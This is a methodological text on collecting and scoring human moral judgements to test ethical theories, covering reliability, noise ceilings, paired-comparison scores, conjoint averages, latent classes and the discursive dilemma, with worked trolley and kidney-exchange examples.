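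People's answers were least stable when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, and used the weights to score the patients. The closer the two patients' scores, the more often the person changed their answer. This is a problem for testing theories, because the cases on which theories disagree are often close.

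A follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), tried to separate people who apply a steady rule carelessly from people whose rule changes. It analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions and found that between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, depending on the pair. It also fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. Some people's answers varied while their models stayed much the same, which suggests careless answering, but other people's models shifted as well.

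However, a change in the fitted model is weak evidence that a person's rule has changed, because 60 choices are too few to estimate their weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with artificial respondents that followed one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of the same artificial respondent agreed on only 89% of predictions, compared with 83% for real people, so much of the apparent change came from the fitting. Keswani and colleagues also found that some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those people may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them, and researchers can't tell which from their choices alone.

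### Whether published effects reappear

Psychological theories predict which verdicts people will give on a case and how changing the case will alter their judgements. A researcher should check that such an effect exists before using it as a test.

*Data from a pre-publication independent replication initiative examining ten moral judgement effects* (Tierney, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2016) describes how twenty-five research groups repeated ten experiments from a single laboratory before the laboratory had published them. In one experiment, people thought worse of a company that gave to charity and then spent even more on advertising the gift than of a company that gave nothing. The original experiments had between 46 and 265 participants each, and the replications had around 3,000 or more. Six effects met every criterion for a successful replication and two failed entirely. Of the other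 two, one was smaller than in the original and one appeared only in the United States.

Ten effects are too few for six out of ten to give a precise rate. If they were a random sample of moral judgement effects, the 95% interval would run from about 31% to 83%. The conditions were also favourable, because the original researchers chose laboratories with relevant expertise and access to people expected to show the effect. Published effects may replicate less often, since journals prefer striking results. Tierney and colleagues report that most attempts to repeat published findings in science have not reproduced the original significant effect.

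One sign of selective publication is that effects shrink as samples grow, because a small study gets a significant result only if it measures a large effect. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an informal review, found this pattern in experiments that made people feel disgusted or clean before judging a case, using methods from hypnosis to a foul-smelling spray. It concludes that the evidence does not support a real effect. Experiments that varied the order of cases also showed some publication bias, but the effect of order seems to be real. A theory that explains why disgust makes people judge more severely may therefore be explaining an effect that doesn't exist.

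### The noise ceiling

If the targets contain random error, even a perfect model will not match them perfectly. The *noise ceiling* is the best score a model could be expected to get.

For each case, let *t* be the average judgement of the whole population and *x* the average in the researcher's sample, so that *x* = *t* + *e*, where *e* is sampling error. Let *V* be the variance of *t* across the cases and *E* the variance of *e*. The *reliability* of the averages is

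*R* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

If the errors are independent, this is also the correlation she would expect between her averages and those from a second sample of the same size.

She can estimate *R* without a second survey. She divides her respondents into random halves, calculates every case's average in each half, and correlates the two sets of averages. A half-sample has twice the error variance, so the expected correlation is

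*r* = *V* / (*V* + 2*E*)

Rearranging gives *E*/*V* = (1 − *r*)/2*r*. Putting this into the first equation produces the Spearman-Brown formula:

*R* = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

If the halves correlate at 0.6, the full sample has a reliability of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. One random split may be unrepresentative, so researchers usually repeat the split many times and average the results.

A perfect model would output *t* for every case. Its covariance with *x* is *V*, because the errors are unrelated to *t*, so its correlation with *x* is

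*V* / √(*V*(*V* + *E*)) = √*R*

With a reliability of 0.75, the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with the judgements is √0.75, or about 0.87. A model can slightly exceed this by chance.

Reliability is the highest possible squared correlation, or share of variance explained, so the highest possible correlation is its square root. People often forget to take the root. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that many researchers who compare models with brain recordings, using the same formulas, treat the reliability itself as the highest possible correlation. With a reliability of 0.75, a model that correlates at 0.80 with the averages would then seem to have beaten the limit, which is actually about 0.87.

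A model's predictions can correlate with half of a human sample more strongly than the two halves correlate with each other. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the two halves correlated at only 0.35 on one measure, while a model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with a half-sample. This can happen because each half's averages contain sampling error and the model's predictions do not. The ceiling for the model's correlation was therefore √0.35, or about 0.59.

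When the predictions contain random error as well, the ceiling falls to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies this adjustment to image ratings. The adjustment also matters when comparing groups of people. If the averages from a panel of experts have a reliability of 0.60 and those from the public 0.75, the two sets of averages should correlate at only about 0.67 even if experts and the public hold the same views on average.

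### How many raters each case needs

The Spearman-Brown formula also works for any number of raters. Let ρ be the reliability of one person's rating, which is the correlation across cases between the ratings of two randomly chosen people. The average of *n* people's ratings then has the reliability

*R* = *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*SCRIBE* (2026) uses this formula to project how reliability would change with more or fewer raters. Solving it for *n* tells a researcher how many people to recruit for each case:

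*n* = *R*(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − *R*))

If ρ is 0.2 and she wants a reliability of 0.9, she needs 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 36 raters per case. A reliability of 0.75 needs 12, and 0.95 needs 76. She can estimate ρ from a small pilot survey. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look in photographs, the ratings had a split-half correlation of 0.356. This implies a reliability of 0.525, a ceiling of about 0.72 and a ρ of 0.138. These figures correspond to about seven raters per photograph, and a reliability of 0.9 would have required about 57.

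An average rating can be reliable even when people disagree. When ρ is 0.2, about four-fifths of the variation in individual ratings comes from differences between ratings of the same case. The average of 36 people's ratings is still reliable because their disagreements largely cancel out. A researcher who reports a reliability of 0.9 should therefore also report how divided people were on each case.

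### What the ceiling depends on

A ceiling applies only to a particular set of cases. Adding obvious cases, such as torturing a child for fun and helping a lost tourist, would increase *V* and raise the ceiling without making anyone's judgements more consistent. It would also raise the correlations of most models, since any sensible theory implies that torturing the child is worse than helping the tourist.

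The ceiling is also an estimate. With 30 cases, a split-half correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.31 to 0.79, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.94. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tests language models against workers' ratings of occupational tasks, reports an estimated ceiling of 0.30 and warns that the figure depends on its assumptions. It adds that such calculations mix differences between raters with differences between the tasks they rated, and cannot replace repeated ratings of the same response.

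An error that shifts both halves in the same way does not lower the ceiling. If most readers misunderstand a case in the same way, or if everyone answers in the week after a notorious crime, the formula will count the resulting shift as part of *t*. Splitting the sample therefore cannot reveal a badly worded case. Maier and colleagues describe the same problem in brain recordings, where shared noise inflates every estimator they studied.

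Finally, the researcher must decide whether lasting disagreement counts as noise. Suppose 20 different people judge each case, and the population's share of yes answers has a variance of 0.02 across cases. With the variance of 0.16 from the Canadian example, the sampling error has a variance of 0.16/20 = 0.008, so the reliability is 0.02/0.028 and the ceiling is about 0.85. This ceiling is correct if she wants to predict the population's judgements, because chance determined which 20 people judged each case.

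But a psychologist might have a model that predicts what these particular respondents will say from their religion and age. For him, only the day-to-day variance of 0.05 is noise. The error variance is then 0.05/20 = 0.0025 out of the same total of 0.028, and the ceiling rises to about 0.95. He can't get this higher figure by splitting the respondents in half, so he has to question the same people twice. Maier and colleagues similarly conclude that when the repeated measurements come from different people, the usual estimators give only a lower bound.

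### Filters for considered judgements

Few survey answers meet Rawls's conditions for considered judgements. Researchers try to meet these conditions more closely by discarding hasty or hesitant answers, or by making people wait, give reasons, read information or discuss the case. Discarding answers changes whose judgements are counted, and the other methods can change what people judge.

Discarding the answers of less confident respondents can change a result substantially. Suppose 600 of 1,000 respondents feel confident and 80% of them approve of an act, while only half of the other 400 do. Overall approval is 68%, but among confident respondents it is 80%. Confident judgements tend to be more stable, so the 80% figure might be easier to reproduce. But it is no longer an estimate of what the public thinks, and people can be confident because they have never heard an objection.

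Excluding fast answers did not make judgements more stable in Boerstler and colleagues' study, where average stability was 93% across all answers and 92% among those that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 or 10 for answers that matched it. People who answer slowly often find the choice difficult. A minimum time can still catch people who click without reading, but raising it further to find more considered judgements may mostly select hesitant ones.

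Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite several experiments in which people revised a moral judgement after reading a strong counter-argument. But waiting and being encouraged to reflect did not protect philosophers from framing effects. If respondents first read two pages about dialysis, their answers show what the public might think after reading those pages, rather than what it thinks now. A policymaker may want to know this, but whoever writes the pages can influence the answers.

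Participants are also more likely to drop out of longer procedures. Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 participants but could analyse data from only 404, because most of the others did not complete three sessions. Those who finish are likely to be more patient or interested than those who drop out.

### When people learn what others think

Discussion gives people reasons and also shows them how many others disagree. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (September 2026) used an experiment to isolate the effect of seeing how many others disagree. They took 135 dilemmas about matters such as money, family and work from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Users had left 54,827 verdicts on these dilemmas. The researchers used a language model to classify whether each commenter sounded certain.

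Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and rated their own confidence. Some then saw what share of the forum's users disagreed with them, some saw how certain the users on each side were, and some saw both. A control group did an unrelated task instead. Nobody saw any arguments, and everyone then answered again.

In the control group, 5.3% of judgements weakened, meaning that the person changed the verdict or became less confident. The figure was 15.9% among people who saw how divided the users were, 10.6% among those who saw how certain the users were, and 12.1% among those who saw both. Where people were not already at maximum confidence, their confidence rose in 8.6% of judgements in the control group and in between 21% and 26% in the other groups.

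When participants saw only the division of opinion, 27.3% of judgements weakened among those who learned that most users disagreed with them, compared with 7.9% among those who learned that most agreed. When participants saw both kinds of information, their judgements still weakened less when people on their own side were more certain, but the other side's certainty had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority keep a correct judgement or prevent it from correcting a mistaken one. The information people saw was randomly assigned, but whether they were in the minority was not, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about causes than the comparisons with the control group.

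The experiment does not show that the revised judgements were better, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It also measured only immediate changes among English-speaking participants, and most of the dilemmas had deliberately close votes. Even so, it shows that people can move towards a majority without hearing any reasons, so a shift after group discussion does not prove that the discussion was good.

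It also shows why a test of any filter needs a control group that answers twice. Without one, the researchers would have attributed the whole 15.9% to the information about disagreement, when a third of that would probably have happened anyway. The control group answered again within minutes, when people could easily remember their first answer, so a week's gap would probably have produced more changes.

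Discussion also makes answers less independent. Suppose 200 people deliberate in 20 groups of ten, and afterwards the verdicts of any two members of the same group correlate at 0.3. By the formula for correlated respondents, their verdicts carry about as much information as those of 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 54, independent people. A researcher who splits the sample to estimate the noise ceiling must keep each group together. If members of the same group end up in both halves, the effects of their discussion will appear in both sets of averages, and the estimated ceiling will be too high.

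## Turning judgements into targets

Once a researcher has answers that people would mostly give again if asked, she has to reduce them to something she can compare with a theory's output. She could use the majority verdict on each case, the average rating, the whole spread of answers, a ranking of the cases, or the weight people give to each feature. Each of these targets discards some information, and a theory can match one well and another badly.

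| Target | What it discards | Theories it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | The size of the majority | Theories that call each act right or wrong |
| Mean rating | Whether people agree | Theories on which acts are better or worse by degrees |
| Full distribution | Which people gave which answers to different cases | Psychological theories that predict how many people will give each answer |
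| Ranking | How far apart the cases are, and which acts are permissible | Theories that compare acts or outcomes |
| Feature weights | Anything the chosen features leave out, and often how they interact | Theories that weigh several considerations, such as Ross's |

Majority verdicts are unreliable when opinion is close to evenly split. With 100 respondents, a 95% confidence interval excludes an even split only if at least 60 agree. A researcher can treat cases with smaller majorities as undecided if she sets the threshold in advance.

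A mean rating can describe a view that nobody holds. If half the respondents rate an act 1 out of 10 and the other half rate it 10, the mean is 5.5, the same as if half had answered 5 and half 6. A theory that implies the act is morally neutral would match the mean equally well in both cases. Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, and respondents may not use the scale that way.

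The full distribution avoids both problems, but a theory that only says "permissible" does not predict a distribution until somebody adds a response model.

### Scores from paired comparisons

If respondents chose between pairs of options instead of rating them, the researcher can convert their choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option *i* a positive strength α*ᵢ* and assumes that

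P(*i* preferred to *j*) = α*ᵢ* / (α*ᵢ* + α*ⱼ*)

It is usually easier to work with λ*ᵢ*, the natural logarithm of α*ᵢ*. The log odds of preferring *i* are then simply the difference between the two scores:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = λ*ᵢ* − λ*ⱼ*

If 75% of people prefer *i* to *j*, the gap between the two options' scores is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Gaps add up, so if *j* also beats a third option by 75% to 25%, the model predicts a gap of 2.20 between *i* and the third option, meaning 90% of people will prefer *i*. The researcher can check this prediction against people's actual choices. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

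Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect many separate justifications for the formula in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. The best-known alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, assumes that people's impressions of each option vary along a bell curve. It would predict 91% instead of 90% in the example above, so the choice between the two models rarely matters much. A more serious problem is that researchers typically fit the Bradley-Terry model as if all the comparisons were independent (*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, 2025). Twenty-eight choices by one person are not independent, so this makes the scores look more precise than they are. One remedy is to recalculate the scores many times from random resamples of whole respondents.

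The gap measures how consistently people choose one option over the other, so a large gap does not necessarily mean a large moral difference. Almost everyone would rather save 101 people than 100, so the gap between those options would be very large, although the extra life adds only 1% to the total. A utilitarian theory should not be penalised for predicting a small difference there.

A single set of scores can also hide a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three patients A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three patients the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

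Kidney exchanges can use such scores to break the ties that Awad and colleagues discuss. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) asked 289 people to choose between fictional patients with eight different profiles and turned their choices into Bradley-Terry scores. A simulated exchange then used the scores to choose between sets of matches with the same number of transplants. More kidneys went to patients with high-scoring profiles, and fewer to those with low-scoring ones. The exact scores mattered little beyond the order they implied. That order made a large difference to patients who were hard to match because of the combination of their own and their donor's blood types, since the exchange often had to choose between them.

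A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), points out that a program with one fixed score for each profile will always choose the top profile over the next one, whether 51% or 99% of people agree. The paper proposes drawing the weights at random from the range of preferences found among respondents, so that a minority's view sometimes determines the choice.

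### How household surveys produced disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much ill health each disease causes, used paired comparisons on a much larger scale. For its 2010 edition, Joshua Salomon and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 220 health conditions in everyday language. Interviewers visited households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania, and telephoned people in the United States. They described two people with different conditions and asked which was healthier. These surveys had 13,902 participants, and another 16,328 people answered online.

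Salomon and colleagues first turned the choices into scores using a model much like Thurstone's. These scores had no natural zero, so they could not be multiplied by years of illness. To fix the scale, they asked some of the online respondents to compare a programme that prevents 1,000 rapid deaths with one that prevents a larger number of non-fatal illnesses. Someone who thinks the programmes do equal good when the second prevents 4,000 cases implicitly gives that illness a weight of 1,000/4,000 = 0.25. On the resulting scale, 0 is full health and 1 is a loss equivalent to death, so a person who lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 loses the equivalent of two years of healthy life. Severe multiple sclerosis got a weight of about 0.71, and mild hearing loss less than 0.01.

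The countries agreed fairly well. The scores from each survey correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled scores, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. But the household respondents helped determine only the order of the conditions and their relative spacing. Online volunteers, who tended to be well educated, determined how bad a condition was compared with death. The weights also depended on how the conditions were described. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from about 0.03 to about 0.2 in the 2013 edition, after researchers rewrote the description to mention difficulty communicating and the worry and loneliness that can result.

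The weights measure loss of health, not moral worth or even overall welfare, so a weight of 0.71 for severe multiple sclerosis does not mean that a person with the condition has a life worth 29% of anyone else's. Many people would consider infertility a terrible misfortune, but it has a very low weight, presumably because respondents did not think an infertile person was much less *healthy*. A set of weights from the 1990s was more open to the charge of ranking lives, because health professionals had produced it partly by comparing extra years of life for healthy people with extra years for people with disabilities.

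Judging who is healthier is not a moral judgement, so disability weights usually belong in the description of a case rather than in the target. To test a theory that doctors should prevent the greatest loss of health, the researcher needs the weights to work out whom doctors should treat under that theory. The researcher can then compare the result with people's judgements about whom to treat.

### The average effect of a feature

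In a choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between options whose features vary at random. The most common way to summarise the answers is the *average marginal component effect*, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (2014). It is the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when one feature changes. The Moral Machine's difference of 0.49 between young and old characters is a figure of this general kind. In *Conjoint Controversy* (2020), Imai explains that the effect averages over the option's other features, its rival's features, and the respondents.

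Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that this average can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. In an example adapted from their draft, which Imai reproduces, five people rank four kidney patients, who are young or old and have waited a long or a short time.

| Rank | Three respondents | Two respondents |
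|---|---|---|
| 1 | Young, long wait | Old, long wait |
| 2 | Old, long wait | Old, short wait |
| 3 | Young, short wait | Young, long wait |
| 4 | Old, short wait | Young, short wait |

Three of the five prefer the younger of two patients who have waited equally long. They choose a young patient over a randomly chosen rival two-thirds of the time and an old patient a third of the time, so the effect of youth is +1/3. The other two prefer older patients, and care more about age than about waiting. They choose a young patient a sixth of the time and an old patient five-sixths of the time, so the effect is −2/3. The average over all five people is (3 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3)/5 = −1/15. A researcher who took this average as the public's view would report a slight preference for the old, although 60% of the public prefer the young.

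The result also limits what she can infer in the other direction. If everyone consistently favours either the young or the old among patients with equal waits, each person's effect in this design must be between 1/3 and 2/3 in size. An average of −1/15 could then occur with anywhere from 27% to 60% of people favouring the young. Abramson and colleagues give a general method for calculating such limits.

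Political scientists disagree about how much this matters. Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto defend the average because it shows how a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, which is what most election researchers want to know. Imai concludes that the two sides agree on what the average measures and disagree only about whether it is useful. In moral surveys, the average can help a psychologist predict what share of choices a feature will win, but it cannot support the claim that most people think the young should come first. A researcher can test that claim by asking people to choose between patients who differ only in age.

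The average also depends on the mix of options people see, a problem de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai studied. Suppose breaking a traffic rule lowers approval by 30 points when it causes a crash and by 2 points when it doesn't. If half the stories include a crash, the average effect is 16 points. If one in a thousand does, which might be closer to ordinary driving, the average is about 2 points. The mix wouldn't matter if rule-breaking had the same effect in every story, but moral considerations often interact. Imai warns against showing every combination equally often unless there is a reason to.

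Feature weights create a further difficulty for theories with absolute prohibitions. *Models of moral decision making* (Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff, 2021) observes that researchers originally designed choice models for consumers looking for the best option within a budget, and that the field has neglected moral choices. The usual model adds up the features, so enough of one can compensate for any amount of another. If pushing a man lowers the log odds of approval by 4 and each additional life saved raises them by 0.2, saving more than 20 additional lives outweighs the objection to pushing. A respondent who believes one must never kill would not push him to save a million. If the survey included only cases with up to five lives at stake, the model could fit her answers well and still misdescribe her view. The special issue that the paper introduces includes an attempt to model such taboo trade-offs.

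### Individuals and camps behind an average

To find out whether an average conceals opposing views, the researcher can estimate how the weights differ between people. If she applies the multilevel approach to people instead of provinces, person *i*'s weight for a feature is

*bᵢ* = β + *uᵢ*

where β is the average weight and *uᵢ* is the person's departure from it, which usually follows a bell curve with standard deviation τ. If β is 1 and τ is 1.5, about a quarter of people have a negative weight. They would count against an act what most people count in its favour.

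*Estimating and using individual marginal component effects from conjoint experiments* proposes calculating a separate effect for each respondent, with some changes to the usual survey design. But estimates for individuals are imprecise, as they were in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, so a researcher who calculates each respondent's weight and measures the spread of those weights will overestimate how much people differ. A multilevel model avoids this by estimating the spread and the error together.

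If people belong to a few distinct camps instead, a *latent class model* describes them better. It assumes a small number of hidden classes, each with its own probability of approving each case. If class *k* contains a share π*ₖ* of the population and its members approve case *j* with probability θ*ₖⱼ*, the probability of a particular set of yes-or-no answers *y* is

P(*y*) = Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* Π*ⱼ* θ*ₖⱼ*^*yⱼ* (1 − θ*ₖⱼ*)^(1 − *yⱼ*)

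where *yⱼ* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The formula multiplies the probabilities of a person's answers within each class, then averages over the classes.

The Canadian example shows why this helps. Of the 100 respondents, 80 permitted diverting the trolley and 20 permitted pushing the man. If nobody permitted the push while forbidding the diversion, then 20 people permitted both acts (as the "fewest deaths" theory does), 20 forbade both (as the "never kill" theory does), and 60 permitted only the diversion. The theory that allows people to divert a threat but not to push anyone matched 160 of the 200 answers, but it fully describes only 60 of the 100 people. The two cruder theories each fully describe another 20, so a psychologist could conclude that each of the three theories is right about some people.

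Real respondents make mistakes, so the researcher can only assign them to classes with some probability. Suppose the classes have those sizes and people give the opposite of their real verdict 5% of the time. Someone who answers yes to both cases probably belongs to the fewest-deaths class, but might belong to the diversion-only class and have answered the footbridge case by mistake. The probability of belonging to a given class and answering yes twice is 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1805 for fewest deaths, 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0285 for diversion-only and 0.0005 for never kill. The person therefore has a 0.1805/0.2095, or 86%, chance of belonging to the fewest-deaths class.

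With only two cases, she had to assume what each class believed. To estimate two classes from the data instead, she needs at least three yes-or-no cases, and preferably many more. She also has to choose the number of classes, usually with a criterion that penalises additional ones. Finding three classes doesn't prove that there are three moral outlooks, because the model will divide even a smooth range of opinion into "strict", "moderate" and "lenient" classes.

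### Testing for a single answer key

Anthropologists sometimes want to know whether a community shares one set of beliefs, such as which illnesses are contagious. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder developed *cultural consensus analysis* in 1986 to find out. They assumed that people share one answer key, which the researcher doesn't know, and that each person *i* knows any given answer with probability *Dᵢ* and otherwise guesses. They called *Dᵢ* the person's *competence*.

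For yes-or-no questions with unbiased guessing, two people's answers match whenever both know the answer, and half the time otherwise. The share of questions on which they match should therefore be

*Mᵢⱼ* = *DᵢDⱼ* + (1 − *DᵢDⱼ*)/2

so *DᵢDⱼ* = 2*Mᵢⱼ* − 1. If two people have competences of 0.8 and 0.5, they should give the same answer 70% of the time. The researcher computes 2*M* − 1 for every pair of people and uses factor analysis to check whether a single competence for each person can reproduce the whole table. By a common rule of thumb, the main factor should account for at least three times as much variation as the next, and nobody should have a clearly negative competence.

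Both conditions are necessary. If a sample is divided equally between two camps that give opposite answers to every case, members of the same camp always agree and members of different camps never do. One factor reproduces the resulting table of agreement perfectly, but it gives half the people a competence of 1 and the other half −1. A researcher who looked only at the size of the factor would report complete consensus, even though the two camps disagree on every case.

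If a shared answer key does exist, the best estimate of it gives more weight to the answers of more competent people. Someone with competence *D* answers correctly with probability (1 + *D*)/2, and their vote should have a weight of ln((1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*)). The weight is 2.20 for a competence of 0.8 and 1.10 for a competence of 0.5, so one person at 0.8 balances two at 0.5. The estimated key can therefore differ from the majority verdict.

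This weighting makes sense for estimating a community's shared norms, but it is risky when the target is moral truth, because "competence" here only means closeness to what others believe. In a society that almost unanimously accepted the subordination of women, the people who rejected it would get the lowest competence scores and the least influence.

### Martin Peterson's moral map

The methods so far start from verdicts about acts. In his 2017 book *The Ethics of Technology*, Martin Peterson started instead from judgements about how similar cases are. He used them to work out when each of five principles applies to an ethical problem about technology. The principles concern costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. He reasoned that we should treat like cases alike, so a principle that clearly governs a typical case should also govern cases that resemble it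 more than they resemble the typical cases for other principles.

To apply the idea, he asked philosophers and engineering students to rate how similar pairs of cases were from a moral point of view. He then used *multidimensional scaling*, which places each case as a point on a map so that the distances between points reflect the ratings as closely as possible. If δ*ᵢⱼ* is the dissimilarity of two cases according to respondents and *dᵢⱼ* is their distance on the map, a standard version minimises

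stress = √(Σ(*dᵢⱼ* − δ*ᵢⱼ*)² / Σ*dᵢⱼ*²)

Low stress means that the map represents the ratings well. Each principle has a paradigm case, and its region consists of all the points closer to that paradigm than to any other. Suppose the paradigm for costs and benefits is at (0, 0), the one for precaution at (4, 0), and a new case at (1.5, 2). The new case is 2.5 from the first paradigm and 3.2 from the second, so the cost-benefit principle applies. Peterson also allows regions to overlap, in which case more than one principle applies and an act can be both right and wrong to some degree.

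Similarity ratings can test theories that verdicts barely distinguish. Fewest deaths treats switch and footbridge as morally the same, so it predicts that they will be close together on a map of the ratings, whereas a theory about personal force predicts a gap. But respondents might rate two cases as similar because both involve bridges, even when asked about moral similarity. The map changes with the number of dimensions, so a case near the border between two principles might move from one to the other when the researcher switches from two dimensions to three. Collecting the ratings also takes a lot of work, because 10 cases make 45 pairs and 30 cases make 435.

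The main philosophical objection is that the map shows which paradigm a case resembles, but not whether the paradigm's principle is right. Peterson can take the paradigms from expert judgement, or calculate them from the cases to which respondents applied each principle. Either way, somebody's moral judgements have already determined which principle applies at the centre of each region.

### When majority verdicts contradict each other

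Majority verdicts can contradict each other even if every respondent is consistent. Suppose three judges consider one act, and all of them accept that an act is wrong if and only if it both deceives someone and harms someone.

| | Does it deceive? | Does it harm? | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

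A majority of the three judges thinks the act deceives, a majority thinks it harms, and a majority thinks it isn't wrong. A theory that includes the principle can match at most two of these verdicts, even though all three judges accept the principle. A noise ceiling wouldn't reveal this limit, because a larger sample of similar people would produce the same majorities.

In a court, one majority of judges can find that there was a valid contract and another that the defendant breached it, while a majority also finds the defendant not liable. Legal scholars had already noticed this problem, which List and Pettit (2002) call the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. They give an example with an even sharper conflict. Three employees will give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can bear the cost. Each employee rejects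 a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but a majority accepts each reason for it.

List and Pettit then proved that the problem also affects methods other than majority voting. Their theorem covers any set of questions that includes two separate claims and the claim that both are true. Ideally, a method for combining people's answers would accept any mixture of consistent individual views, treat all people alike, and treat all claims alike, so that two claims accepted by the same people get the same collective answer. They showed that no method with these properties can guarantee collective judgements that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. A researcher who wants a coherent target has to give up one of these requirements.

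She could stop treating all claims alike. If she applies the principle to the majority's answers about deception and harm, she concludes that the act is wrong. This makes sense when those answers are more trustworthy than the overall verdict. But the target then depends on the principle, so it can't be independent evidence for it. She could instead keep the majority's verdict that the act isn't wrong and reject one of the other two answers, but she can't determine from the votes which one to reject. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which claims should come first, since one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

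Requiring larger majorities can prevent inconsistency, but it leaves some questions unanswered. If there are *k* claims, a researcher can accept a claim only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of people do. Fewer than 1/*k* of people then reject each accepted claim, so those who reject at least one make up less than the whole population. At least one person must therefore accept all the claims together, and since that person is consistent, so is the set. In the example, *k* is 3 and every majority is exactly two-thirds, so no majority is large enough for the researcher to accept a claim.

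A group could also let one person decide, but that defeats the purpose of a survey. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting stays consistent if the judges can be lined up so that, for every claim, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of judges, the majority then agrees with the middle judge on every claim. Discussion may help if it brings people's views into this pattern. The three judges above can't be lined up this way, but the researcher can check whether her real respondents can.

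For testing theories, it is often better not to combine the answers into collective verdicts. If she reports shares instead, she finds that two-thirds of the judges see deception, two-thirds see harm and one-third think the act wrong. These figures are consistent, because one-third of the judges see both. She can also test the principle on each judge separately, by checking whether those who see both deception and harm call the act wrong and the others call it permissible. The principle then correctly predicts all three verdicts.

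Principles with many conditions make the conflict more likely. The traditional doctrine of double effect permits an act that does harm only if four conditions hold. If 80% of people think each condition holds in a given case, and their opinions on the four are independent, only 41% will think that all four hold. Large majorities would then accept each condition while a majority opposed the act, even if every respondent applied the doctrine correctly.

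## Scoring a theory's predictions

A researcher scoring a theory against her targets needs the theory's verdict on each case, a way to convert that verdict into the same kind of number as the target, and a rule for measuring the distance between the two. An invented example shows how much these choices matter. She has asked 100 people about four trolley cases. Theory U, a simple utilitarian theory, permits all four acts because each kills one person and saves five. Theory M forbids using a person as a means of saving others, so it permits only diverting the trolley in the switch case.

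| | Share who approve | U | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.85 | permits | permits |
| Loop | 0.60 | permits | forbids |
| Footbridge | 0.30 | permits | forbids |
| Transplant | 0.10 | permits | forbids |

Most people approve of the acts in switch and loop, so U matches two of the four majorities and M matches three. But trolleys don't appear in either theory, so the researcher had to make several assumptions to fill in the last two columns.

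### From a theory to a verdict

Awad and colleagues complain that many theories of moral judgement are stated only in words, and predict little more than that people will choose one option more often in some circumstances than in others. They want each theory written as an algorithm that takes a specific case and gives a precise verdict.

For a utilitarian theory, the algorithm needs numbers for how good or bad each outcome is and how probable it is. In footbridge, count every death as an equal loss, and let *p* be the chance that the man's body stops the trolley. Pushing him causes one death for certain and five more with probability 1 − *p*, while doing nothing causes five. Pushing is better if

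1 + 5(1 − *p*) < 5

which means that *p* must be above 0.2. The table assumes that *p* is 1. If it were 0.1, U would forbid the push.

In transplant, let *q* be the chance that the killing becomes known, and *L* the number of people who would then die because they were afraid to go to hospital. If all the transplants succeed, killing the healthy person is better only if the expected number of deaths, 1 + *qL*, is less than 5. With *q* at 1% and *L* at 1,000, that number is 11, so U forbids the killing. If the researcher changes only this assumption, U matches three majorities, the same number as M. If she also sets *p* at 0.1, U matches all four.

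A rule-based theory needs definitions instead. On one definition, a bystander uses someone as a means whenever the plan would fail without that person's body, so M forbids turning the trolley in loop. A narrower definition adds that the plan must require moving or cutting the person. The one person in loop is already on the track, so M would permit the diversion and match all four majorities too.

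With these additions, U and M give the same verdicts on all four cases, so their scores cannot distinguish them. The researcher needs another case on which their verdicts differ, such as a footbridge story in which the man's body will certainly stop the trolley.

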